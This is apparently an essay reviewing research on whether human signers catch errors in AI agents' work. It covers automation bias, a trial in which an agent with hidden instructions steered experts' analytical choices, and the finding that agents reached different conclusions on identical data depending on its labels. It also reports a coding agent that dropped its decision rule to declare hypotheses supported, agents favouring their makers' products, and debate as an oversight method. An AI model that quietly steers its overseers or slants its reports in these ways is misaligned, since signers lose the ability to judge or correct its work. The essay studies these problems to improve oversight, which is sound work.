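Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed the clinical research and concluded that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single or weakly designed studies, which do not establish how large or lasting the harm is. That seems right about the size of the harm, but it is harder to dispute that relying on AI can do harm, because students, pilots, radiologists and physicians all followed outputs that other evidence in front of them contradicted.

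### Do people defer to machines or to any recommendation?

A reviewer might accept a wrong draft from a human assistant as readily as one from an AI agent. If so, replacing the agents with junior staff would not solve the problem. Most of the experiments so far had no human adviser for comparison, so they cannot show whether this is true. In earlier work, Vinas and her colleagues ran the drug experiment on internet users without describing the classification as AI-based and found the same pattern, which hints that the effect may not depend on people knowing the advice comes from AI.

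Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this question on 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a plainly wrong grade of 5 out of 10. A checklist marked each of the five answers as correct or incorrect, so the teacher could work out the fair grade. The fair grade was 8 for some teachers, which made the 5 too harsh, and 2 for others, which made it too lenient. The researchers randomly attributed the 5 to either a colleague or an AI grader. The teacher then entered their own grade.

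When the grade was too harsh, teachers ended up an average of 1.39 points from the fair grade if they thought a colleague had given it, and 1.59 points if they thought AI had. Adjusting for differences between the teachers widened the gap to 0.30 points, or 22%. When the grade was too lenient, the averages were 1.93 points for the human label and 1.81 for the AI label, a difference that chance could easily explain.

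The average error of 1.39 points among teachers who thought they were correcting a colleague is at least as important as the 22% increase when the grade was labelled as AI, which has attracted most of the attention. These teachers made large errors even though the recommended grade was three points off and the checklist made the right answer clear. That suggests that a good part of what looks like deference to machines is a tendency to stay close to whatever number is already on the page.

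The result for lenient grades is also less certain than it seems. The plausible range for the label's effect ran from 0.63 points in favour of the AI label to 0.41 points against it, so the label could have mattered as much for lenient grades as for harsh ones. However, a combined analysis found that the label's effect depended on whether the grade was too harsh or too lenient.

Goulas and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to perceived ability. Megalokonomou told Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." This explanation is plausible but weakly supported. Teachers answered the questions about the grader's ability after giving their own grade, so some may have been justifying that grade. They also rated the human grader as more able than the AI in both scenarios, which is hard to reconcile with their deferring to the AI because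 it seemed more competent.

In *Human AI interactions in public sector decision making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some participants believed that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. The study found no automation bias, in that participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert.

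This is a narrow use of the term, because a participant who defers equally to an algorithm and an expert counts as unbiased but would still sign a wrong recommendation from either. The finding is good evidence that participants don't defer more to algorithms than to experts, but much weaker evidence that they would catch an algorithm's mistakes.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found in their second study that participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The researchers call this selective adherence, and it did not differ significantly between algorithmic and human predictions. Reviewers are therefore more likely to accept a wrong recommendation that fits their prejudice than one that conflicts with it, and an average catch rate can hide which people are harmed by the errors they miss.

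The pattern did not appear among the 1,345 civil servants in the third study, which took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory outcomes. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination, but nobody tested them before the scandal, and they may differ from the earlier participants in other ways. The studies therefore do not show that officials follow advice selectively.

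Snow (2021), in *From satisficing to artificing*, interviewed front-line public officials about their use of algorithmic tools. Most combined the tool with their own judgment, some avoided it, and few simply deferred to it. Interviews help show how officials understand their work, and can reveal avoidance that experiments with planted errors tend to miss. But they are weak evidence that officials catch mistakes, because people may describe a more careful procedure than the one they followed, as the pilots who shut down an engine did.

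*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026), a randomised trial, also provides some contrary evidence from real clinics. It compared notes by physicians who had a chatbot's assessment of the patient with notes by physicians who did not. A classification program could barely tell the two sets apart, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. The physicians do not seem to have copied the chatbot wholesale. However, the comparison did not single out cases where the chatbot was wrong. If it was usually right, physicians could have accepted its rare mistakes without making the two sets of notes look different.

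### What raises or lowers acceptance

Experience helps in some settings. The very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study caught more than twice as many wrong suggestions as the inexperienced ones. The physicians in the drug experiments had more than ten years' experience on average, yet they made the same mistakes as internet users. This is probably because radiologists have seen thousands of mammograms and can judge the image themselves, whereas nobody had any experience of the fictitious disease in the drug experiments. Experience with automation may even be a hazard. Mosier and colleagues found that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors. An arbitrator with 30 years in construction disputes might therefore be good at spotting an implausible delay claim but no better than anyone else at noticing that an exhibit is missing.

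In the first drug experiment, neither the physicians' attitudes to AI nor their opinion of the system's reliability predicted how they used it, so scepticism offered little protection against its mistakes. Among the Greek teachers, those who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology deferred most clearly to harsh AI grades. Goulas and colleagues caution that some of these differences are uncertain, so they are a poor basis for choosing who signs off. They still cast doubt on the assumption that the people most comfortable with AI will supervise it best.

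The evidence on workload comes mainly from simulators. Parasuraman and colleagues found in 1993 that people overlooked failures of an automated monitor when they had other tasks to do at the same time, but not when watching it was their only job. Neither the medical experiments above nor the grading experiment compared heavy with light workloads. A signer with 60 files a day probably catches a smaller share of errors than one with six, but the size of the difference is unknown.

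Past reliability probably makes errors harder to catch. In the same 1993 experiment, people missed more failures when the automation had been consistently reliable than when its reliability varied. Rare errors are also easier to miss, as Wolfe and colleagues found with simulated baggage. The later experiments planted errors far more often than a good system would make them, so the catch rate in everyday use could be even lower.

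The direction of the error matters, but no single rule fits the results. Teachers were more likely to leave a harsh grade unchanged when it came from AI, and inexperienced radiologists followed suggestions that exaggerated the danger. The readers in Nottingham, however, resisted false alarms and missed cancers that the tool had not marked. The studies differed in both the task and the form of the output, and an unmarked area on an image is much less noticeable than a rating or a grade. A benefits office cannot infer from these studies whether its reviewers would be more likely to accept a wrong refusal or a wrong payment, and would need to test both.

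Review of long, detailed arguments is the least studied condition and the one that matters most for agents. The reviewers in these experiments had to judge a single button, rating, label, grade or short recommendation, and the evidence against it was usually easy to get. A signer may instead receive 30 pages of fluent argument, with citations, in which one premise is wrong. The extra detail could make the error easier to find, because it exposes each step, or harder, because there is more to check and the rest is convincing. The agents will also have chosen much of the evidence that the signer would use to check them, which neither Skitka's faulty aid nor the AI grader did.

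## How far do agents decide the case by choosing and presenting the evidence?

An agent that chooses the evidence can bias a decision without stating anything false, so a signer who checks every claim in the file may find nothing to correct.

### How a file can settle the outcome

Suppose an agent prepares the file on the subcontractor's $60,000 claim for extra excavation, and gathers the documents itself instead of receiving them from the parties. It searches the site diaries and invoices but not the foreman's text messages, one of which shows that the crew dug less than it billed for. The signer can open every document the file cites and still not learn that the message exists.

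A summary can leave out evidence that the agent did collect. If a surveyor expressed doubts in one line of a 200-page report, the agent may drop that line when it condenses the report to two pages. The signer could still find the line in the full report, but the summary is meant to save them from reading it.

The choice of method matters too. An agent could price the digging at the contract's rate per cubic metre or at what the work actually cost, and if the draft shows only one of these sums, the signer can't tell from it that there was a choice. The order of presentation can also influence the signer, an effect psychologists call anchoring. If the draft opens with an award of $60,000, the signer starts from that figure, much as the Greek teachers stayed close to the grade already on the page.

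*Flippin' heck* (Klement, 2026) describes an experiment that isolates the effect of a summary. Language models condensed the management commentary in quarterly reports from the 100 largest US stocks to 20 points each. Google's Gemini then recommended buying, holding or selling each stock, once from the summary and once from the full text. Gemini changed its recommendation about 11% of the time when it reread the same full text, so only changes beyond that rate can be attributed to the summary. A public office could run a similar test by having officials decide a sample of cases from the original documents, but it would also need to measure how often two officials disagree when both read everything.

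### The Anthropic trial

The best evidence on method and presentation comes from a randomised trial that the AI company Anthropic published in October 2026. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert makes the decisions that matter. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption on 50 specialists in causal inference, the use of data to work out what caused an outcome.

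The specialists evaluated an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative and recommended either rolling it out or discontinuing it. They worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial. Before reaching a recommendation, they had to make four analytical decisions, each between two defensible options. Turner's *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026) lists these decisions.

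| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | By how much their results changed over time (difference-in-differences) | By the level of their results, after adjusting for other differences |
| Which farms to assess | The cooperative's full membership | Only the farms enrolled in the programme |
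| How to weight the farms | Every farm equally | Each farm by its production |

Choices like these can reverse a conclusion. Suppose the programme raises output by 10% on nine farms that grow 10 tonnes each and lowers it by 10% on one farm that grows 110 tonnes. The average farm gains 8%, but the cooperative's total output falls by 1%. Both calculations are correct, and which one matters depends on whether the cooperative cares more about its typical member or its total harvest.

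For each participant, coin flips determined which option the agent would favour on the four decisions and on the final recommendation. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for that option, not to falsify data, and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way. None of the participants suspected that it had these instructions.

Participants chose the option that the agent favoured in 86% of the analytical decisions. This somewhat overstates the agent's influence, because a coin flip determined which option it favoured, and someone who ignored it completely would have matched it half the time. Participants chose a given option 72 percentage points more often when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative, which is a better measure. Unless some of them deliberately went against the agent, about 72 of every 100 decisions would have been different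 if the coin had landed the other way.

In 77% of decisions, the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position, and it rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option. Participants seldom made up for this, and in 39% of decisions they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. When participants had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time.

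### What the analysts' explanations leave out

Afterwards, participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When Herdagdelen and colleagues asked participants to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, some almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

The figures do not establish that the other 85% failed to notice the agent's influence. An analyst asked why they weighted every farm equally would naturally give a reason for doing so rather than say who suggested it. If the agent had persuaded them, they would also repeat its argument in good faith. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or merely went along.

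People can also be wrong about what influenced them. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and undergraduates property listings with manipulated prices. The prices influenced both groups' valuations equally strongly. The undergraduates admitted this, but the estate agents largely denied it and credited their professional judgment.

Someone reading the participants' explanations could not have told how much the agent had contributed, even if the participants themselves knew. This is a problem for any system that asks signers to write down their reasons as proof of independent judgment. Participants who always followed the agent were also as sure of their recommendation as the rest, so their confidence would not have identified them either.

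### From the four decisions to the recommendation

The agent's direct influence on the final recommendation was weaker. Participants recommended a policy 17 percentage points more often when the agent favoured it, but a gap this large could plausibly have arisen by chance (p = 0.069). The agent may also have made them more willing to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate, but that 23-point effect was even less certain (p = 0.110). Each participant made only one recommendation, so the trial could not measure these effects precisely.

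The agent could also affect the recommendation indirectly, because the recommendation rested on an estimate determined by the four earlier decisions. The agent's leanings on those decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations correctly, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This analysis was exploratory, and with so few participants the 82% could be partly luck. The explanation is still convincing, because most analysts probably recommended what their estimates supported, and those estimates depended on choices in which they had mostly followed the agent.

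If an agent largely decides the case by choosing and presenting the evidence, a signature at the end comes too late to protect the decision. The analyst can honestly say that the recommendation follows from the analysis, and a second reviewer who checks the arithmetic will agree. Turner warns that an analysis can look sound while depending heavily on judgment calls that its author barely considered.

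Some features of the trial probably made the agent more influential than it would usually be. It was instructed to take a side, and an ordinary agent might state its preference less insistently. The participants knew the statistical methods but were new to the subject, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. An arbitrator with decades in construction would have firmer views on how to price an excavation. There was only one task, with synthetic data and a fictional client, so a poor recommendation harmed nobody. Herdagdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had begun. This is a smaller concern, because an effect of 72 points does not depend on fine details of the analysis.

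### Do agents have leanings of their own?

Coin flips determined the agent's preferences in the trial, so the main result is weak evidence of what an agent does without assigned preferences. Herdagdelen and colleagues tested this separately and found that the agent chose the same five options, including the final recommendation, in 91% of runs.

In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) tested whether such preferences can come from an agent's beliefs about the subject. Yang first measured which propositions four agents considered more likely, then gave them identical data under different labels. In the medical task, the agents analysed 20,000 synthetic health records and decided whether an exposure caused throat cancer. The files described the exposure as alcohol, COVID-19 vaccination or "exposure X".

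The data contained the same harmful effect under every label. A correct analysis would find that the exposure nearly doubled the odds of cancer. An analyst could shrink or remove the estimated effect by adjusting for follow-up visits and medication, which is a mistake because these came after the exposure and may have resulted from it.

The agents found harm most often when the exposure was labelled alcohol and least often when it was labelled vaccination, and the unnamed exposure fell in between. Yang found the same pattern when agents looked for fraud in election data labelled as Venezuelan or American, and when they forecast whether an attack on Cyprus or Taiwan would succeed. Some agents also ran more analyses or chose different methods when the label changed, most clearly in the medical task.

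Yang does not think this is always a defect. Alcohol is a known cause of throat cancer, so a sensible epidemiologist would also demand stronger evidence to blame a vaccine than to blame alcohol. But a signer usually wants to know what these particular records show. If the agent discounts the records because it doubts that vaccines cause cancer, and the signer then discounts the agent's report for the same reason, the doubt counts twice. The signer cannot correct for this without knowing what the agent believed.

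*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) found that a slanted starting point had less effect than in Yang's study. The researchers ran Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex 20 times each on real survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Prompting the agents to take the view of an anti-immigration researcher changed their methods but not their overall estimates or conclusions. The two findings are compatible, because a view supplied by a prompt may have less effect than one the model already holds, and Yang built the datasets so that different methods would give different answers.

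A blunter instruction, to look for results that supported the hypothesis, did more damage. When Alizadeh and colleagues gave it to Claude Code, the agent's estimates hardly changed, but the share of runs that declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%. The agent mostly did this by leaving out the rule for deciding what counts as support. A signer who read only the conclusion would have been misled.

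Agents can also favour particular suppliers. *The Quiet Bundling* reports that when coding agents could freely choose which company's AI tools to build into a program, Claude chose Anthropic's more than 80% of the time and Codex chose OpenAI's almost always. Codex mostly switched when the researchers described the rival's tools as better. A procurement officer who asks an agent for a shortlist should therefore worry about which suppliers it considered, as well as whether it describes each one accurately.

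### Does everyone end up using the same methods?

Human analysts also bring beliefs to their work. The immigration data came from an earlier project in which 73 research teams analysed the same material, and their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. A later analysis found that the researchers' prior views were associated with their choice of method. But the teams did not all share the same views, so anyone who compared their results could see how much those results depended on the choice of method.

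That variety may disappear if many people use one agent, but Alizadeh and colleagues did not find that their agents settled on a single strategy. One agent run could be as varied as a human team's work. Claude Code produced an average of 53 statistical models per run and Codex 18, compared with 16 per team in a sample of the human teams. The one sign of uniformity came when the agents combined the survey's questions into an overall measure of support. Both agents' estimates then differed from the human teams' in the same direction, apparently because the agents built the measure from a more uniform set of questions.

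The farm trial probably understates this risk, because the coin flips pushed participants in different directions. If all 50 had followed the agent's own preferences, most would have measured the same outcome in the same way and could then have cited one another as confirmation.

Disputes between opposing experts are especially vulnerable to an agent's bias. *The Damages Expert's New Blind Spot?* (Balisagar, 2026) observes that courts have long worried about experts who favour the side that pays them, and that two opposing experts may now both be biased towards the same machine. Suppose each party to the excavation claim hires an expert, and both experts use an agent that tends to choose the contract's rate per cubic metre. The arbitrator would take the opponents' agreement as strong evidence that the method is right.

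It is unclear how far uniformity has already spread. In a post on its early-2026 survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists, Anthropic warns that AI's "distinctive analytical choices could stamp our collective understanding" of the economy and society. This is a forecast about wider adoption, and the survey's figures on who uses the tools are not evidence for or against it.

### Is it a mistake to follow a defensible suggestion?

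An analyst could fairly object that none of this is an error. Both options in the farm trial were reasonable, the agent argued honestly, and the analyst had to choose one of them. People often take suggestions from colleagues. The catch rate cannot apply here because there was no wrong recommendation to correct.

The objection holds for a single decision with little at stake. If two ways of weighting farms are equally good and give similar results, an analyst who spends an hour choosing between them wastes that time. The objection is weaker when the options lead to different outcomes, as they did in the trial. An honest argument for one side is also a poor reason to choose it if nobody heard an equally honest argument that was available for the other side.

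How much this matters also depends on what the human's signature is meant to guarantee. A cooperative that only wants a competent analysis loses little if its analyst follows the agent. But a party to an arbitration has agreed to a human's judgment, so it loses something if the agent's preference determined the method, even if the arbitrator might have chosen the same method alone.

The effects also add up over many cases. For example, a benefits office's rules might let officials average a claimant's irregular income over either three months or twelve. Officials who choose for themselves will treat similar claimants differently, which is also unfair. An agent that always uses twelve months would make the office more consistent, but it would also systematically refuse claimants whose income has recently collapsed. The office may have good reasons to adopt that rule, but it should do so openly,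 so that claimants can contest it, rather than let the agent's preference become the rule unnoticed.

The participants suspected nothing, which shows that whoever writes an agent's instructions could use them to influence many signers. A supplier or manager who wanted fewer payments would not need to make the agent lie. KIberblick points out that a review that looks only for errors will miss this influence, because each decision is defensible.

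### Making the choices visible

Herdagdelen and colleagues propose that agents show people the decision points as the work proceeds, and that people state their own assumptions. An agent could ask for the person's view before giving its own, or present the best case for each option, which resembles the debate procedures other researchers have tested. Herdagdelen and colleagues also advise organisations to decide which judgments a person needs to make independently, and to allow time for them. The trial did not test any of these remedies.

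The study's results offer some support for asking people for their own view before they see the agent's. Participants who had already volunteered a view kept it 40% of the time when the agent disagreed, while participants overall went against the agent in only 14% of decisions. However, those who volunteered a view were probably surer of it than the average participant would be, so requiring everyone to state one might help less. KIberblick suggests that analysts write down their own inclination before prompting the agent, which takes almost no effort and gives them something to compare with the result.

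Turner recommends standing instructions that make the agent list its choices and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. This would probably work well for choices the agent identifies. It would help less with sources the agent never identified as options, which would also be missing from a log of discarded evidence.

An organisation can also leave the agent less to decide. When Yang specified more exactly what the agents should estimate and more clearly which records came after the exposure, the labels had less influence, though they still had some. In the excavation claim, the arbitrator could fix the pricing method and the list of sources before the agent opens the file. The arbitrator would then have to think about the method before seeing which side it favours.

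## Are decisions more accurate with a human signature than without one?

A signer who catches many of an agent's mistakes can still lower overall accuracy by overriding correct drafts. The net effect depends on how often the agent is wrong, how often the signer catches its mistakes, and how often the signer overrides a correct draft.

### The accuracy condition

Let *p* be the chance that a recommendation is wrong, *d* the catch rate and *f* the wrongful override rate. Without a signer, the share of wrong outcomes is *p*. With one, it is *p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*f*, which adds the errors the signer missed to the ones the signer introduced. The signature therefore improves accuracy only if

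*p* × *d* > (1 − *p*) × *f*

Suppose that agents prepare 10,000 cases and get 5% of them wrong, and that the signer corrects 30% of the errors but wrongly overrides 1% of the correct recommendations. The signer then corrects 150 errors and introduces 95 new ones, so errors fall from 500 to 445, or one fewer for every 182 signatures.

If better agents get only 1% of decisions wrong, the same signer corrects 30 errors and adds 99, so the total rises from 100 to 169. The signer adds more errors than they correct whenever the agents' error rate is below *f* / (*d* + *f*), or about 3.2% with these numbers.

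Both rates would probably change as the agents improved. People miss more errors when errors are rare, which lowers the catch rate, *d*, but a signer who has learned to trust the agents may also change fewer drafts, which lowers the wrongful override rate, *f*. When 5% of recommendations are wrong, sign-off improves accuracy only if *d* is more than 19 times *f*, and when 1% are wrong, only if it is more than 99 times *f*. A signer who approves everything corrects no errors and introduces none, so accuracy stays the same.

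### Seven groups of clinicians

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) derives a closely related condition and examines it in seven clinical studies. In each, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then gave a final diagnosis. The published counts are detailed enough to calculate both rates.

| Task | AI alone correct | Catch rate | Wrongful override rate | Final decisions correct |
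|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI scans | 80% | 66% | 20% | 77% |
| Heart tracings | 70% | 29% | 17% | 66% |
| Spinal X-rays | 78% | 86% | 11% | 88% |
| Bleeding risk in the bowel | 83% | 49% | 16% | 78% |
| Small bowel lesions | 81% | 39% | 10% | 80% |
| Severity of ulcerative colitis | 80% | 63% | 10% | 84% |
| Colorectal lesions | 73% | 42% | 5.5% | 80% |

The clinicians improved on the AI in three of the seven studies. The radiologists who read knee scans corrected two thirds of the AI's errors but still lowered accuracy, because they also rejected a fifth of its correct answers. The doctors who examined colorectal lesions corrected a smaller share of the errors but rarely rejected a correct answer, and they raised accuracy by seven points.

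In the three successful studies, the clinicians were slightly more accurate than the AI before they saw its answer. In the four unsuccessful studies, the AI was more accurate. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. Their counts are at least as much evidence of stubbornness. In all four unsuccessful studies, clinicians kept a wrong first diagnosis despite correct advice more than five times as often as they gave up a correct one for wrong advice.

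The three groups that improved on the AI's accuracy were all checking an AI that was wrong in at least a fifth of cases. With the same catch and override rates, they would have lowered the accuracy of an AI that was wrong in 10% of cases. Five of the studies used simulated AI, and the spinal study, which had the largest gain, involved only seven orthopaedists.

### What hundreds of experiments found

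The clinical pattern also appears in much larger collections of evidence. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 300 results from over 100 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the combination gained 0.46 standard deviations when people were stronger than the AI and lost 0.54 when the AI was stronger. However, *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the experiments from 2022–23 showed no overall effect, and that the losses came in decision tasks while content creation showed gains.

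Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) therefore had AI agents search for, read and pool studies of generative AI. The agents found 420 suitable papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination scored 0.35 standard deviations below the better of the two working alone. The combination did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, although such tasks may have differed in other ways. The researchers ran only small checks of the agents' work, but the result closely matches the one they had reached by hand.

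These figures do not directly show whether a signature makes decisions more accurate. The benchmark is the better of the person and the AI, but an organisation deciding whether to require a signature needs to know whether the person improves on the AI. The two comparisons are the same only when the AI is stronger. Signing is also a different task from answering a question with AI help, because a signer can leave a finished draft as it is. A signer would probably override fewer correct answers and catch fewer wrong ones.

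### Physicians, AI and the two together

In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 physicians an hour to diagnose up to six cases based on real patients (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). The median score was 76% for physicians with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, but that figure comes from only three runs with a prompt the researchers had refined beforehand, so it partly reflects their skill at writing prompts.

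Later trials found that AI helps physicians more than this, but they did not show that physicians improve on the AI's own results. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, built a version of GPT-4 that set out where it agreed and disagreed with the clinician. Of the 70 physicians in the trial, those who first answered alone scored 75%, rising to 82% after they consulted it, and those who consulted it first scored 85%. The AI alone scored 87% according to the results section and 90% according to the abstract, which was not significantly different from the physicians who used it. A better way of working together seems to have closed most of the gap that Goh and colleagues found.

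A more recent trial used a much stronger model, GPT-5.4. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) asked 101 physicians to write management plans for cases like those that generalists refer to specialists. Access to AI improved their plans, but physicians who used it still scored below the leading models alone. They often left out appropriate steps that the AI had suggested. The scoring may exaggerate this shortfall, because the automated grader tended to count a step as missing if the plan only implied it, and physicians probably write more tersely than language models.

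Wu and colleagues calculated that if the physicians had kept their own plans and added every recommendation the assistant made, the combined plans would have outperformed both the physicians and GPT-5.4, so the physicians did contribute something. This supports letting signers add to a draft more freely than they delete from it, at least when the likely fault is an omission.

Some studies find that people improve on AI. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people and AI systems answered 81.7% of quiz questions correctly. Choosing the best AI on the team for each question would have given about 75%. Only 7.7% of final answers differed from both AI suggestions, so people contributed mostly by choosing between the two.

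The closest example to signing a draft is *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, a study of simulated conversations about end-of-life care. Readers rated AI drafts that physicians had revised above texts written by AI or physicians alone. However, they were judging explanations rather than decisions, and the revised drafts' advantage over the physicians' own texts was larger for empathy than for medical validity. The study is therefore weak evidence that an arbitrator's edits would make an award more correct.

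### Fact-checkers who trusted themselves too much

The most direct test of when to involve a person is a fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025). The researchers paid members of the public to classify statements from Wikipedia as true or false. Participants could search the web and saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. The researchers had adjusted these estimates against known answers, so that about 70% of the statements rated 70% likely were in fact true.

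In the first experiment, 1,501 participants classified 73.5% of statements correctly, about the same as the 73.3% they would have scored by always following GPT-4o. They did better than the AI when its estimate was close to 50%, but worse when it was below 33% or above 69%. On the statements with estimates close to 50%, they were right 62% of the time, well above chance.

Participants responded too little to the AI mainly because they overestimated their own knowledge. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting distrust of the AI would have raised it by only 0.1 points. An earlier study found the reverse among radiologists, who judged their own information fairly well but gave the AI too little weight. Both errors lead people to override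 correct recommendations.

Participants also made less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement it rated certainly true than on one it rated 50% likely to be true. This made their own judgments only modestly worse, but the same tendency lets wrong recommendations through. The two findings are compatible with automation bias, since a person can approve a wrong answer because they barely looked at it and change a right one because they were too sure of a half-remembered fact.

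A second experiment compared several ways of dividing the work.

| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| AI on every statement | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, people without its estimate otherwise | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, people with its estimate otherwise | 74.9% |

The best arrangement was more accurate than having people decide everything and took less than half as much of their time. Showing people the AI's estimate in the uncertain cases made almost no difference. The gain came from giving each statement to either people or the AI, depending on which was better at that kind of statement.

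GPT-4o is now an old model, so Agarwal and colleagues updated the estimates in August 2026 with GPT-5.6 Sol. With web access, Sol classified 86.4% of statements correctly. The researchers predict 83.0% accuracy if people see Sol's estimate and make every decision, and 86.7% if people and Sol divide the decisions in the best way, with people deciding 13.9% of statements. Having people make every decision would therefore produce about a quarter more errors than leaving every decision to Sol, while the best division would improve accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points.

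Nobody tested people with Sol, so the prediction assumes that they would respond to a given probability as they did in 2024. They might defer more to a model with a better reputation. Some of Sol's apparent errors are actually faults in the answer key. The researchers checked 20 and found that 12 had wrong or ambiguous labels.

### Should confident cases go without a signature?

These results are a good reason to automate the decisions on which the AI is confident. Signers improve accuracy little on those decisions and may reduce it, and they could spend the hours saved on uncertain cases. In the 10,000-case example, if agents could identify 8,000 cases in which only 1% of their recommendations were wrong, leaving those unsigned would avoid about 79 wrongful overrides but miss 24 corrections.

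Those cases are hard to find. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) sent questions to people when GPT-5-mini had low confidence, on tasks that ranged from science questions to detecting deception. Accuracy rose only from 68.9% to 69.3%. The model was about as confident when wrong as when right, and people were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. The participants were recruited online, and specialists might have helped more. Agarwal's estimates worked better partly because they could be calibrated on thousands of statements with known answers. A benefits office rarely has such a record, particularly for claims it refused. Disagreement between agents could also help identify these cases, but it has weaknesses too.

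Opponents of automation also argue that agents do worse in real work than in tests. Wu and colleagues offer some support for this, since every model they tested did worse when physicians changed case details that should not have affected the advice. If an agent is wrong in 2% of test cases but 5% of real ones, the signer in the example would be useful in practice despite seeming harmful in the test. But the signer's catch rate may also be lower in practice, where the work is hurried and nobody has planted errors to find. An organisation therefore has to measure both the agent's error rate and the signer's catch rate under its own working conditions.

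A stronger objection is that averages treat all errors alike. The accuracy condition counts a missed cancer and an unnecessary follow-up appointment as one mistake each. When agents get 1% of the 10,000 cases wrong, the signer in the example prevents 30 errors and causes 99. Requiring the signature is still worthwhile if the prevented errors are on average more than 3.3 times as harmful as the new ones, which could easily be true if signers check most carefully for disastrous errors.

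A human signer is probably less likely to catch a serious error when nothing in the draft points to it. Wu and colleagues found that applying a model's advice directly could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order a critical test. A signer may not notice that a test is missing from a plan that looks sensible, so the risk of severe errors justifies requiring a signature only if the signer has a realistic way of finding them.

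A signature has purposes besides accuracy, and some people may have a legal right to a human decision. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that society may prefer humans to make final decisions even in fact-checking. If humans do make them, their second experiment suggests showing people the AI's assessment, which raised accuracy by about 3.5 points. Their forecast for Sol implies that leaving final decisions to humans would add roughly three to four errors per 100 statements. The parties to an arbitration might accept extra errors at that rate to have a human decide, but patients waiting for a diagnosis might not.

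## Does it help the signer to hear agents argue both sides?

The analysts in the farm trial usually heard a good argument for one option and seldom asked about the other. In a debate, the signer hears AI agents argue for opposing answers and attack each other's cases, then decides between them. Researchers have tested debate mainly on factual questions with known answers, so the results apply to benefit claims or arbitrations only by analogy.

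### How a debate works

Suppose an arbitrator has to decide whether a subcontractor gave notice of extra excavation in time. One agent must argue that it did, and another that it did not. Each writes an opening argument that quotes supporting documents, then reads and answers the other's argument, often over three rounds. The arbitrator reads the exchange and picks a side. The agents know the file better than the arbitrator does, but each must point out whatever the other got wrong or left out.

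In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. They hoped that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In their example, two agents advise a traveller on where to go on holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The traveller may not have thought of any of this but can judge each step. The exchange stays short because the agents follow one disputed point and skip the rest, such as the quality of the beaches.

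In theory, an opponent greatly extends what a limited judge can decide. With a single agent, the judge can only confirm an answer that passes a check the judge can carry out quickly. With an opponent, the first agent wins if it has an answer that passes the check whatever objection the opponent raises. Further rounds add replies and counter-replies. Irving and colleagues show that with enough rounds and perfect play, the judge can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, while checking one agent's answers covers only the class NP, which most computer scientists believe is much smaller.

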